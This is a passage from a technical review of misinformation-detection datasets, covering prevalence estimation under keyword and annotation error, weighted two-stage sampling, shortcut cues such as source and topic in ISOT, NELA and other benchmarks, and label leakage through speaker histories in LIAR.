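They began with ordinary sampling error. To add annotation error, they measured how often the first fact-checker's label changed after review in posts that two fact-checkers had labelled, then simulated corrections at the same rates for posts that only one person had labelled. For the keywords, they used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new lists of the same length from the original list, so that some keywords appeared more than once and others not at all. They then calculated prevalence from the posts that each new list would have retrieved, to see how much it varied. A final analysis combined 100 keyword lists, 100 samples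 of posts for each list and 100 sets of corrections for each sample, which makes a million simulations for each group of posts.

| Platform | Sampling error only | Keywords varied | Keywords and labels varied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TikTok | 20.1% (17.9 to 22.6) | 19.8% (12.6 to 25.5) | 20.7% (14.8 to 26.9) |
| Facebook | 11.9% (10.2 to 13.9) | 11.9% (10.1 to 13.8) | 14.0% (12.0 to 16.0) |
| X | 8.7% (7.3 to 10.4) | 9.1% (5.9 to 14.0) | 9.3% (6.6 to 13.6) |
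| Instagram | 6.7% (5.4 to 8.2) | 6.7% (5.4 to 8.1) | 7.6% (6.2 to 9.0) |
| YouTube | 6.8% (5.4 to 8.4) | 6.8% (4.4 to 9.5) | 8.2% (5.7 to 11.0) |
| LinkedIn | 1.3% (0.7 to 2.2) | 1.3% (0.6 to 2.0) | 1.7% (0.9 to 2.6) |

Varying the keywords more than doubles the width of TikTok's interval. Correcting the labels affects the widths less but raises most of the estimates, because the first fact-checkers missed misinformation more often than they mislabelled other posts as misinformation. Science Feedback's figures for the same wave already include a similar correction, which probably explains why several figures in the first column are lower than theirs.

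The intervals for smaller groups are much wider. For TikTok posts in French, sampling error alone gives a range of 37.5%–48.9%, and varying the keywords and labels widens it to 21.7%–52.1%.

The narrow intervals for Facebook and Instagram are misleading because Amarasinghe and colleagues did not have the keyword lists for those platforms' posts and so could not vary the keywords. They say researchers did not retrieve posts by keyword on these platforms, but Science Feedback reports using keyword searches on both.

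Even the widest intervals are probably too narrow. Resampling the keyword list shows how much the result depends on particular keywords, but it can't account for posts that use none of the listed words or correct for a list that leans towards misinformation. TikTok's October figure of 25.0% falls within the first wave's widest interval, which is another reason to be cautious about the apparent increase. The comparison is still somewhat more reliable than either figure alone, because the researchers used the same keyword method both times and some of the error should cancel out.

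### What each sampling method misses

Keyword searches are only one way to find posts, and every method leaves something out:

| Method | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Represents every post in the population | Most kinds of falsehood, unless the sample is very large |
| Keyword search | Finds many posts on a subject | Posts that use other words, or put the claim in an image or speech |
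| Sample by views | Represents what people see | Falsehoods with small audiences, including new ones that may spread later |
| Fact-checkers' archives | Provides carefully researched verdicts | Claims that journalists did not choose, and nearly all ordinary content |
| Pre-selection by a classifier | Finds many false posts cheaply | Falsehoods that the classifier does not recognise |

A simple random sample is the best basis for estimating the workload of a detector that will process every post. SIMODS's 25% prevalence would suit a detector that checked only popular posts on the project's five subjects. It would be wrong for one that processed every TikTok post, because most posts there have few views and many are about dancing or sport.

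Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to draw a random sample. Science Feedback wants regulators to require samples large enough to estimate prevalence to within two or three percentage points. It also wants platforms to explain how they drew the posts and to include any they later removed. A margin of 2.5 points takes about 1,000 posts when prevalence is 20%, but it is too wide for LinkedIn, where estimated prevalence is about 1%. A margin of 0.25 points there would take about 6,000 posts.

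Keyword searches can give very different results depending on their purpose. In its pilot study for the European Commission's code, TrustLab searched for terms associated with disinformation and measured the share of false results. That share estimates what people will find if they look for disinformation, and it can be high even on a platform where most users never see any.

Fact-checkers' archives can't provide a prevalence estimate at all, because they have no count of the posts that journalists looked at and ignored.

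### Datasets selected by a detector

A classifier can make rare falsehoods much easier to find, but treating everything it flags as false is risky. Huang and colleagues call a collection made this way a detector-defined dataset. In their finance example, 59% of the announcements the detector found were false, but that average isn't representative of any of the three groups of days, whose rates ranged from 0% to 82%.

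Two detectors that look equally strict can also produce very different datasets. In a simulation where 2% of the candidates were real events, one detector had a false positive rate of 36% and a precision of 5%, while the other had a false positive rate of 0.27% and a precision of 88%. This difference would not be visible in the dataset, because each detector records its false positives as real events.

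The detector's mistakes are systematic because it selects items that resemble its target. If a classifier uses the word "hoax" as a sign of misinformation, "hoax" will be common in the dataset whether or not false posts use it more often. The mistakes can weaken a real pattern or exaggerate it. When Huang and colleagues measured how prices moved after announcements, the false events made the movement look weaker by one measure and stronger by another.

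Their data come from one futures contract and one type of detector, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about misinformation datasets. But the same problem arises whenever a classifier searches a large population for something rare. They recommend reporting the prevalence in the population, the detector's recall and its false positive rate. Estimating them requires checking samples of both the items the detector rejected and those it accepted.

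### Combining a screen with a random sample

A researcher can use a classifier to find more false posts and still estimate their true number. Suppose that a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 are false. A screening program flags 20,000 posts, including 6,000 of the false ones, and misses the other 4,000. The researcher can afford to have fact-checkers label 5,000 posts, and randomly chooses 2,000 of those that the program flagged and 3,000 of the rest:

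| | All posts | False posts | Posts labelled | False posts found, on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 980,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 12.2 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 612.2 |

A simple random sample of 5,000 posts would contain only about 50 false ones. The two-stage sample has about 612, which is much better for training a detector. However, 12% of the labelled posts are false, compared with 1% on the platform, so the researcher has to weight them. Each labelled post from the flagged group represents 20,000 / 2,000 = 10 posts, and each one from the other group represents 980,000 / 3,000 ≈ 327. The estimated number of false posts on the platform is therefore

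20,000 × 600 / 2,000 + 980,000 × 12.245 / 3,000 ≈ 6,000 + 4,000 = 10,000

A real sample contains a whole number of false posts. Finding 12 in the unflagged group would give an estimate of 9,920, and finding 13 would give 10,247.

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. If p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ ≈ 0.0041 are the shares of false posts in the flagged and unflagged groups, it is

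√[20,000² × p₁(1 − p₁) / 2,000 + 980,000² × p₂(1 − p₂) / 3,000] ≈ √(205² + 1,141²) ≈ 1,160

About 97% of the estimate's variance comes from the unflagged posts, because that sample contains only about a dozen false posts and each one adds 327 to the estimate. Labelling more flagged posts would hardly reduce the variance. Skipping the unflagged posts would save 3,000 labels, but the researcher would know nothing about the 4,000 false posts the program missed.

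For a simple random sample of 5,000 posts, the standard error would be about 1,410. The screen therefore finds 12 times as many false posts but reduces the standard error by only 18%. The best split for estimating prevalence would be about 640 flagged and 4,360 unflagged posts, with a standard error of about 1,010. That sample would contain only about 210 false posts, so the right split depends on whether the researcher cares more about measuring prevalence or collecting examples.

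All of this assumes the fact-checkers make no mistakes. If they wrongly labelled just 1% of the accurate posts in the unflagged sample as false, that would add about 30 posts, each with a weight of 327. The estimate would rise by about 9,800, nearly doubling. It is therefore worth having a second person check every unflagged post that the first one calls false, which would take only about 40 extra checks here.

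The weights also matter to anyone who later uses the 5,000 posts to test a detector. The screening program flagged about 32% of the accurate posts in the dataset, compared with 1.4% of accurate posts on the platform. An unweighted test would therefore greatly overweight accurate posts that resemble misinformation and greatly underweight the ordinary posts that make up nearly everything on the platform.

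## When source, topic or date gives the label away

Even a dataset with realistic class proportions gives misleading scores if its true and false items come from different sources. A detector can then learn to recognise the sources instead of judging truth. Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut because it predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with whether an item is true.

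The ISOT corpus is an extreme case. All 21,417 of its real articles come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. If the labels are accurate, a model could classify every article correctly either by working out whether its claims are true or by checking whether it reads like Reuters. The two methods would give different answers for a false Reuters report or an accurate article from a flagged outlet, but ISOT has no articles labelled that way. Training on ISOT therefore doesn't favour the harder method, and a model's test score will be the same whichever one it learns. Adding more articles from the same outlets wouldn't change this.

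Verma describes the problem in terms of mutual information, which is how much the source of an article reveals about its label:

I(source; label) = H(label) − H(label | source)

H(label) is the entropy of the labels, a measure of their uncertainty, and H(label | source) is the uncertainty left once the source is known. In ISOT, H(label | source) is zero, so the mutual information equals H(label), which is about 0.996 bits when 46% of the articles are fake. It would be lower outside the dataset, because unreliable outlets also publish accurate articles and reliable ones make mistakes.

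### Removing the obvious giveaways from ISOT

Verma measured how much of a typical high score on ISOT comes from cues that are easy to remove. The test used logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word or pair of words a weight and adds the weights up. It can't look anything up. These are its F1 scores for fake articles:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Subject field only, without the article | 1.000 |
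| Headline and text, uncleaned | 0.9935 |
| Headline and text, without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Headline and text, without "Reuters" and datelines | 0.9886 |
| Headline and text, with both removed | 0.9814 |

Topic labels are useful only if true and false items share them. In ISOT, the real articles have the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", while the fake ones have six others, such as "left-news" and "US_News". A model can therefore classify every article correctly from the subject label alone.

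The text also gives the label away, because the name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Before cleaning, 19.4% of the test articles were exact copies of training articles, so the model could label them by memorizing the training set.

Removing all this lowered F1 by only 1.21 points, because the difference in style runs through the whole text. The model still scored 0.933 when trained on just 543 cleaned articles, 0.927 with headlines alone, and 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 single words that most influenced its decisions. The words that most strongly marked an article as real or fake had little to do with whether it was true. The signs of a real article were news agency habits, such as "said" and the names of weekdays, while those of a fake one were web-publishing terms such as "video", "featured image" and "Getty".

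### Testing on different topics

Verma then trained models on some subjects and tested them on others, which is called a topic-disjoint split. The training articles had the subjects "politicsNews", "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test articles were real ones from "worldnews" and fake ones from the three remaining subjects. The best of four simple models had scored 0.9905 on a random split of the cleaned data, but it scored 0.8067 on the new topics.

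However, the share of fake articles in the test set had also fallen, from 46.1% to 11.9%, which by itself lowers F1. To correct for this, Verma randomly dropped real articles from the test set until 46.1% of it was fake again, and averaged the results over 20 draws. F1 rose to 0.9427, a loss of 4.8 points instead of 18.4.

Verma concludes that the changed proportions and a badly placed threshold explain most of the fall. This is somewhat misleading, as the model's error rates show. On the random split it had a recall of 98.8% and a false positive rate of 0.6%. On the new topics, recall was 95.0% and the false positive rate was about 5.5%. Applying each pair of rates to each proportion gives these F1 scores:

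| Error rates | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---:|---:|
| From the random split | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| From the new topics | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The change in proportions alone would have lowered the score by less than two points if the model had made errors at the same rates as before. The new error rates would have lowered it by about five points at the old proportions. Together they lowered it by 18, because a ninefold rise in the false positive rate has a much larger effect when 88% of the articles are real. The matched score is the right one for comparing the model's ability on the two test sets. But a user with the new topics at the new proportions will get 0.81, and most of that drop would have been avoided if the model had classified the new topics as well as the old ones.

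A more powerful model, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), did worse when Verma trained it on the same articles. It scored 0.9993 on the random split but 0.26 on the new topics, or 0.69 with the proportions matched. It flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. It may have learned to treat only Reuters' political coverage as real, because all the real training articles were about politics. It still ranked the articles fairly well, and the best possible threshold would have raised its F1 from 0.26 to 0.80. But finding that threshold requires labelled articles on the new topics, which someone deploying a detector may not have.

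The validation scores did not reveal this problem. DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on the validation set because its articles came from the same subjects as the training articles. On the new topics, its F1 averaged 0.26 over five training runs, with similar results in each. This is good evidence that a stronger model can be worse at handling a change of topic, but Verma tried only one such model and did not tune its settings.

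Splitting the articles by date had little effect on the scores. The best simple model scored 0.977 on the most recent articles, or 0.991 with the proportions matched, and DistilBERT scored 0.992. Verma attributes this to the publishers' styles, which hardly changed over the period. A researcher who tested only on later articles would have concluded that the detector was robust.

Even the topic split is too easy in one respect, because the real articles in the test set still came from Reuters and a model could keep relying on Reuters' style. The result is therefore little evidence of how these models would treat accurate articles from other news outlets. ISOT's subjects also partly reflect where and when the articles were collected, so the drop in performance can't be attributed to topic alone.

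### From ISOT to LIAR

Verma trained three models on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, a completely different source. Their ROC-AUC scores were 0.54, 0.56 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which would have been right 56% of the time.

This is strong evidence that a high score on ISOT does not carry over to checking political claims. It is weaker evidence about news articles, because the test changed the length of the texts (LIAR statements average 18 words, ISOT articles 415) as well as their source. A short statement also contains little of the evidence needed to judge it, so a text-only model might fail on LIAR even if it had learned something useful about fake articles. Verma suggests repeating the test on another set of articles. Kishi and colleagues partly did this in the experiments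 described earlier, and their model trained only on ISOT also did badly on two other fake-news datasets.

### Keyword and date checks

Thibault and colleagues devised two quick checks that can find shortcuts in many datasets at once. For the keyword check, they take the 40 most frequent words in a dataset, leaving out common ones such as "the", and train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the labels from those words alone. They compare its macro-F1 with that of random guessing in proportion to the labels, which is about 50%. A much higher score means that a few words are enough to predict many of the labels.

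Six of the datasets of short claims failed: CoAID, IFND, MM-COVID, TruthSeeker2023, Twitter15 and Twitter16. So did six of the nine datasets of longer texts, including ISOT. In TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention a politician are labelled false, though the labels vary more for tweets that mention Trump. Tweets with "Pfizer" or "Michigan" are consistently labelled false, and those with "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labelled true. Much of this is probably due to how the dataset was built, since a single fact-checking verdict can determine the label of more than a hundred tweets that share an unusual word.

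The date check works the same way but gives the program only the date of each item. For tweets without a date, Thibault and colleagues use the first three digits of the tweet's ID, which depend on when the tweet was posted. Among the short-text datasets, the date predicted the label best in Twitter15 and Twitter16, where it alone gave an F1 above 80%. GPT-4, which read the tweets without searching the web, scored 67% on Twitter15 and 56% on Twitter16. A detector that scored 80% on these datasets might therefore have learned only when people were discussing each rumour.

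Twitter15 combines tweets found by searching for rumours listed on two fact-checking sites with real news taken from Twitter's general stream. Twitter16 was collected in a similar way. When different kinds of items are collected separately, their dates can easily differ.

ISOT also fails the date check, although Verma's models did well when tested on later articles. These results are compatible because the date check measures whether the date predicts the label, whereas the date split measures whether a model trained on older articles still works on newer ones. In ISOT the date does predict the label, partly because 2,926 fake articles fall outside the period that the real ones cover. Verma used only the period that has both kinds, and a model can easily pass that test by recognising Reuters' style.

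A dataset can pass both checks and still contain shortcuts. The keyword check looks at only 40 words, while the difference in ISOT's style remained after the removal of 1,000. DeFaktS passes both, although its annotators labelled tweets by style rather than truth. A failure can also reflect a real pattern, since false claims may be more common on some subjects or during some events. Most datasets don't record dates, so nobody can run the date check on them.

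### Memorising publishers

Researchers knew about these problems well before Verma's audit. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) tested whether models were memorising publishers in the 2018 edition of NELA, which labels each article according to its publisher. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on headlines and articles. Each set was split evenly between the two labels, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

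| Labels | Publishers in the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Real | Also in the training set | 96.9% |
| Randomly shuffled among publishers | Also in the training set | 95.0% |
| Real | New | 80.4% |

The shuffled labels had nothing to do with reliability. A good newspaper might be labelled "unreliable" and a conspiracy site "reliable", so the model could do well only by recognising each publisher. It was nearly as accurate as with the real labels. This doesn't prove that it also relied on recognising publishers when the labels were real, but the fall in accuracy of more than 16 points on new publishers suggests that it largely did.

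Accuracy on new publishers also depended heavily on which ones Zhou and colleagues held out, ranging from below 60% in the worst of five random splits to above 90% in the best. The model did better on publishers that resembled training publishers with the same label. A single split could therefore greatly overstate or understate how well a detector handles new publishers.

Zhou and colleagues found no clear decline when they tested the models on articles from each month of 2019, which agrees with Verma's date split. They found a different shortcut in FakeNewsNet, which collects articles through fact-checking sites. A simple model that read only headlines was right about 78% of the time, while BERT reached only 81% with the full articles. The simple model's strongest signs of an unreliable article were words like "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to fact-checkers'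 choice of stories, since many of the unreliable articles were celebrity clickbait. They recommend running a simple model on any new dataset and looking at the words it relies on.

### Six kinds of unfamiliar articles

In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) built a much larger test, misinfo-general, from the NELA collections. It has 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dating from 2017 to 2022. They removed duplicates, which made up about 22% of the 6.7 million articles they had matched to publishers, and masked publishers' mentions of themselves. They took new reliability labels from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check.

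The benchmark tests six kinds of change: time, event, topic, publisher, political bias and type of misinformation. For each one, Verhoeven and colleagues left some articles out of the training data and compared the detector's results on those articles with its results on more familiar ones. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The detector scored 0.46 with an ordinary random split.

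| Change | Articles left out of training | Familiar articles | Left-out articles |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Time | Same publishers, other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Event | COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topic | The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publisher | Publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Political bias | Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Political bias | Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
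| Type of misinformation | Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Type of misinformation | "Questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The pandemic caused no drop in performance, even though it introduced many new words. Verhoeven and colleagues think this is because established publishers wrote about it much as they wrote about everything else. The worst result came from training on left-leaning and centrist publishers and testing on right-leaning ones. A detector with this weakness could treat one side of politics much less fairly than the other, and an overall score would not show it.

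Performance dropped less on new publishers than in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and the variety of the training data seems to be one reason. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on only the largest publisher in each reliability class, the performance gap between familiar and new publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5, even though they still had hundreds of thousands of training articles. A dataset like ISOT, with a single source of real news, is therefore a poor choice for training however many articles it has.

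Verhoeven and colleagues also trained the detector to name which of 488 publishers each article came from. It did badly, with a coefficient of 0.18, so recognising individual publishers can't fully explain its results. It may still have recognised types of publisher, such as tabloids or conspiracy sites, which is easier.

The scores depend on the model as well as the data. The researchers kept most of the detector's weights fixed, which probably limited what it could learn. On a smaller sample of 28,000 articles, the detector scored 0.41, compared with 0.52 for DeepSeek Reasoner, a language model that works through a problem before answering. But the reasoning models often mentioned the reputations of publishers and people quoted in an article, so a model that already contains information about many publishers can use the source as a shortcut even if it wasn't trained on the benchmark's data.

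The benchmark also has the weakness of other datasets that label articles by publisher. When Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from a range of publishers, they judged only 30 to be probably or almost certainly not credible. The benchmark is more useful for comparing how change affects detectors than for measuring how well they recognise false articles.

### Reversing a shortcut

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested shortcuts more directly by reversing their link to the label in the test set. For example, most false items in the training set might have a negative tone and most true ones a positive tone, while the test set has the opposite pattern. A detector that judges truth should be unaffected, but one that relies on tone will get most test items wrong.

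Wan and colleagues did this with 16 datasets and four features: sentiment, style, topic and how predictable the wording is. Reversing sentiment cut the accuracy of one detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, from 89.7% to 31.0% on PHEME and from 85% to 35% on Twitter15, but only from 96.1% to 90.2% on the vaccine dataset AntiVax. Some of the test sets seem to have been tiny. The PHEME figures, for example, match 26 and 9 correct answers out of 29. Accuracy also rose in a few cases, so the results for individual datasets are not very reliable.

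In a second experiment, they had a small language model, Llama 3, rewrite the items to create shortcuts. For instance, the false items might have simple words in training and complex words in the test, with the opposite for the true items. The DeBERTa detector's average accuracy across the 16 datasets was 80.2% under normal conditions. These are its results with the reversed shortcuts, and after Wan and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts by having the language model paraphrase or summarise every text:

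| Shortcut | No remedy | Paraphrased | Summarised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% |

An accuracy of 6% is far worse than guessing, so the detector had learned the shortcut almost perfectly and applied it to items where it gave the wrong label. Training on the sentiment version also made detectors up to 26.7% better at ordinary sentiment classification, although they were not trained for that task.

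This experiment shows that detectors readily use shortcuts, but not how much they rely on them in ordinary datasets, where the patterns are weaker and rarely reverse completely. Paraphrasing the texts helps a lot, but it doesn't restore the original 80%. It can also reduce accuracy when the inserted pattern had little effect. With attempts to imitate authors of different ages, for example, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 71.9%. Wan and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing may slightly change whether a text is true.

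### Cleaning and splitting a dataset

Removing duplicates and publishers' names takes little effort and is always worth doing, but it can achieve little, as ISOT shows. Verma removed only exact copies, so lightly edited versions of the same agency story could still be in both the training and test sets. Even after Verhoeven and colleagues' more thorough cleaning, many articles kept bylines and donation requests typical of one publisher.

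Disjoint splits show much better how a detector will handle new sources or topics. The validation set should be disjoint too, or it will be as misleading as DistilBERT's was. For tweets labelled through fact-checks, it makes sense to keep all the tweets about one claim in the same set. Results vary so much with the publishers held out that a researcher should try several splits and report the range. Dates had little effect on the models Zhou and colleagues tested, but they still recommend splitting by date as well as publisher, because stronger models might memorise events.

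A disjoint split measures this problem but doesn't fix it, because the detector can still learn the same shortcut from its training data. The split also needs several sources in each class, so ISOT alone can't be used to test a detector on real articles from a new publisher.

### Matching the topics of true and false items

If false and true items cover the same topics in similar numbers, a model can't use the topic to predict the label. Torabi Asr and Taboada (2019), in *Big Data and quality data for fake news and misinformation detection*, illustrate the risk of imbalance with technology news. The fact-checked articles they studied included few technology stories, most of them false. A detector trained on these articles would probably call any technology story false. It would score well on test articles with the same mix of topics, so the error would go unnoticed.

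Some earlier datasets have matched topics, but they are small. One pairs 240 real stories with 240 fake versions that crowdworkers wrote. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that this kind of matching introduces another shortcut, because a model can learn to distinguish the original writers from the people who altered their work. Matching broad subjects may not be enough either, since the Celebrity dataset contains only celebrity news but still fails Thibault and colleagues' keyword check.

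Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner (2025), in *Four Shades of Life Sciences*, matched topics on a larger scale. Their dataset divides 2,603 health and science texts on 14 topics into scientific articles, popular articles, alternative medicine and disinformation, with a similar number of texts on each topic in every class. They trained BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, and tested it on 511 texts about three new topics: climate change, pandemics and urine. Overall F1 was 0.88 on a standard test set and 0.89 on the new topics, but F1 for disinformation fell from 0.89 to 0.83.

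This is good evidence that the model does not depend much on topic. It could still depend on source, because the scientific articles come from the archive PubMed Central while the disinformation comes from sites such as Mercola.com and the Natural News network. Seidlmayer and colleagues found that the words separating the classes included "references", "abstract" and "homeopathic", as well as "Delhi", because many of the alternative medicine articles come from India. They recommend testing the model on new sources but did not do so themselves.

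The approach also deliberately treats style as evidence of disinformation, on the grounds that people who want to mislead tend to write in a distinctive way. This may help identify familiar kinds of websites, but it won't help with a false claim in a well-written scientific paper, and it could penalise an accurate article written in an emotional style.

### True and false items from the same publisher

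The most direct remedy is to collect both true and false items from each source, so the source no longer predicts the label. Verma suggests using articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected, along with accurate articles from the same outlet on the same topic. A model that had only learned to recognise the outlet would then do no better than chance.

Such pairs would be hard to collect in large numbers, because someone has to check each article and reputable outlets retract few of them. Mistakes by reputable outlets are also unlike the inventions of a disinformation site, so a detector trained on them might miss deliberate falsehoods. Collecting accurate articles from unreliable sites would help, but it requires the article-by-article checking that publisher labels were meant to avoid. The dataset maker would also have to remove correction notices, which would give the label away.

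Yoo and KhudaBukhsh reduced false alarms by adding anticontent, but every YouTube comment they added had the label "not misinformation". A model could learn from this that anything written like a YouTube comment is not misinformation. Including some false YouTube comments in the training data would make that shortcut less useful.

### Evaluation Quality Assurance

Thibault and colleagues recommend that every paper on misinformation detection include a step they call Evaluation Quality Assurance, in which researchers explain why their data can support their conclusions instead of assuming that a well-known dataset is good enough. At a minimum, researchers would read 25 random items that the detector got right and 25 that it got wrong, checking the input, output and label of each. They would also measure problems with tools such as the keyword and date checks, and report any they could not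 rule out. For example, a paper that tests a general-purpose detector only on American politics should list that as a limitation.

Reading 50 items is a very good way to find vague claims and labels that don't fit their text, but it is less good at finding shortcuts. An ISOT article that a model labels correctly because of its style looks the same as one it labels correctly for a good reason, and a reader won't notice that an article also appears in the training set. A sample this small can also miss obvious defects. If 5% of the correctly labelled items had one, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 28% of the time.

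Verma's diagnostics fill some of these gaps. They include training a model on everything except the text, training one on 1% or 2% of the data, and counting the test items that also appear in the training set. A high score in either training test means the labels may be too easy to guess. The diagnostics are quick enough to run on any dataset of this size, since all of Verma's tests with simple models took about twelve minutes on one computer. But they can only reveal shortcuts that somebody thought to test for, so a detector can pass all of them and still fail on a source that differs from the training data in some other way.

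## LIAR: fact-checked political statements as a benchmark

LIAR's true and false statements all come from the same fact-checking site, so it avoids the problem that makes ISOT so easy. Whitehouse (2024), in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, found that they are also similar in length, with the truer statements averaging 18 words and the falser ones 17. LIAR also passes Thibault and colleagues' keyword check. Its main weaknesses are how PolitiFact chose the statements and the extra information that comes with each one.

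### Construction and first results

Wang collected the statements through PolitiFact's data interface. Most date from 2007 to 2016. Each statement is listed with its subject, context (such as a debate or a TV advertisement) and speaker, along with the speaker's job, state and party. The most common subjects include the economy, health care and taxes. Republicans made 5,687 of the statements and Democrats made 4,150. Another 2,185 have no party affiliation, including many Facebook posts.

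Each statement in LIAR has one of six ratings: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true or true. The classes are nearly even, with 2,063 to 2,638 statements each, except for pants on fire, which has 1,050.

A few of LIAR's labels come from PolitiFact's ratings of whether politicians have changed their position on an issue, which are "full flop", "half flip" and "no flip". Wang treated these as duplicate labels and converted them to false, half true and true. But a senator who changes her mind about a policy hasn't necessarily said anything false. Some items in LIAR consist only of a topic, such as "On redistricting" or "On banning earmarks", and make no claim that could be true or false. These items probably come from the same ratings.

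To check the ratings, Wang read PolitiFact's reports on a random sample of 200 statements and recorded whether the reporters' analysis seemed right. The agreement had a kappa of 0.82. This is good evidence that the verdicts follow from the reports, but weaker evidence that a second fact-checker, starting from the statement alone, would have reached the same verdict.

The first results were poor. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 20.8% on the test set. Wang's best text-only model, a convolutional neural network, reached 27.0%, and adding all the metadata raised this to 27.4%. That gain, which Wang calls significant, amounts to about five statements out of 1,283. On the validation set, adding all the metadata lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 24.7%, and adding any single field, such as party or job, lowered accuracy on the test set.

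### PolitiFact's choice of statements

According to WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, PolitiFact's creator Bill Adair considered one question the most important when its journalists choose what to check: "would your average reader look at that and wonder – is it true?" In *Principles of PolitiFact Florida and the Truth-O-Meter*, Adair (2011) writes that the site checks claims by elected officials and others who speak up in American politics. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking* adds pundits, celebrities, interest groups and viral images to the list.

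Adair's question excludes most of what politicians say, such as a senator's statement that the budget vote is on Thursday, because nobody wonders whether such statements are true. The share of falser statements in LIAR (44%) therefore doesn't estimate how often politicians say false things, and the subjects of its statements don't show what politicians usually talk about.

In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) object in particular to using these ratings to judge speakers. Suppose a politician makes 1,000 factual claims, 30 of them false, and PolitiFact checks 20 of the false ones and 10 of the others. The dataset will show 67% of the politician's claims as false, when the true figure is 3%. A model that learns to rate this speaker's claims as false will do well on other statements PolitiFact chose, but badly on the speaker's ordinary remarks.

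The selection could also be politically uneven. LIAR has 37% more statements by Republicans than by Democrats, which might reflect the crowded Republican primaries of 2012 and 2016, the editors' views, or both. The dataset doesn't show which, because it omits the statements that the journalists didn't check.

PolitiFact answers that it is doing journalism. *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* lists independence, fairness and transparency among PolitiFact's core principles and says that it publishes to give citizens the information they need to govern themselves. That is a reasonable defence of checking the claims readers wonder about, since checking a random sample of political speech would waste most of the reporters' time. But it doesn't make the results suitable for estimating how honest a party or a politician is, and researchers who use them that way are at fault.

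### The speaker-history leak

LIAR also includes a "credit history" for each speaker, which *Sentimental LIAR* (2020) lists as five counts, one for every rating except "true". Mitt Romney's history is 19 pants on fire, 32 false, 34 barely true, 58 half true and 33 mostly true.

The counts include the statement that the model is supposed to judge. Take a speaker with only one statement in PolitiFact's records:

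| Rating of the statement | History as released | History after subtracting the statement |
|---|---|---|
| False | One "false", zeros elsewhere | All zeros |
| Half true | One "half true", zeros elsewhere | All zeros |
| True | All zeros | All zeros |

In the middle column, the history always reveals the label, so a model can label these statements perfectly without reading them. Even an all-zero history identifies the label, because "true" is the only rating without a count. Many speakers probably have histories like these. *A Decision-Based Heterogenous Graph Attention Network for Multi-Class Fake News Detection* (2025) counts 3,318 speakers with an average of fewer than four statements each, and a few speakers, like Romney, raise that average with far more.

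Wang warned about this in the original paper and told users to subtract the current statement's label. That fixes the case in the table, but not every case. Suppose a speaker has two false statements and one half-true statement. After subtraction, each false statement has a history of one false and one half true, while the half-true statement has a history of two false. If the two false statements are in the training set, a model that also sees the speaker's name could infer totals of two false and one half true. When the third statement appears in the test set with a history of two false, the missing rating must be "half true". The data allow this inference, though a model might not learn to make it.

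Wang also gives only one set of totals for each speaker, so the "history" of a statement from 2008 seems to include ratings from years later. A safer history would count only earlier statements from the training set, but LIAR has no date column, so researchers would have to find the dates themselves.

Pelrine and colleagues note that in earlier studies most of the metadata helped little, but the credit history helped a lot. Some of that benefit may be real, since a speaker with many false statements may well make another. But unless researchers report how they handled the current statement in that history, readers can't tell how much of the score comes from the leak. Pelrine and colleagues left out all the metadata, partly because a history is useless for unknown speakers, such as newly created bot accounts.

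### Turning six ratings into two

Many researchers reduce the six ratings to two. The usual method counts pants on fire, false and barely true as false, and the other three as true. Other groupings are possible, and they change the dataset a great deal:

| Grouping | Counted as false | Counted as true |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usual cut, between barely true and half true | 5,669 (44%) | 7,167 (56%) |
| Barely true counted as true | 3,561 (28%) | 9,275 (72%) |
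| Half true counted as false | 8,307 (65%) | 4,529 (35%) |

*Experiments with truth using Machine Learning* (2024) puts barely-true statements in its "true" class, as Thibault and colleagues' conversion probably did. The rating's name makes this mistake easy. PolitiFact later changed it to "mostly false".

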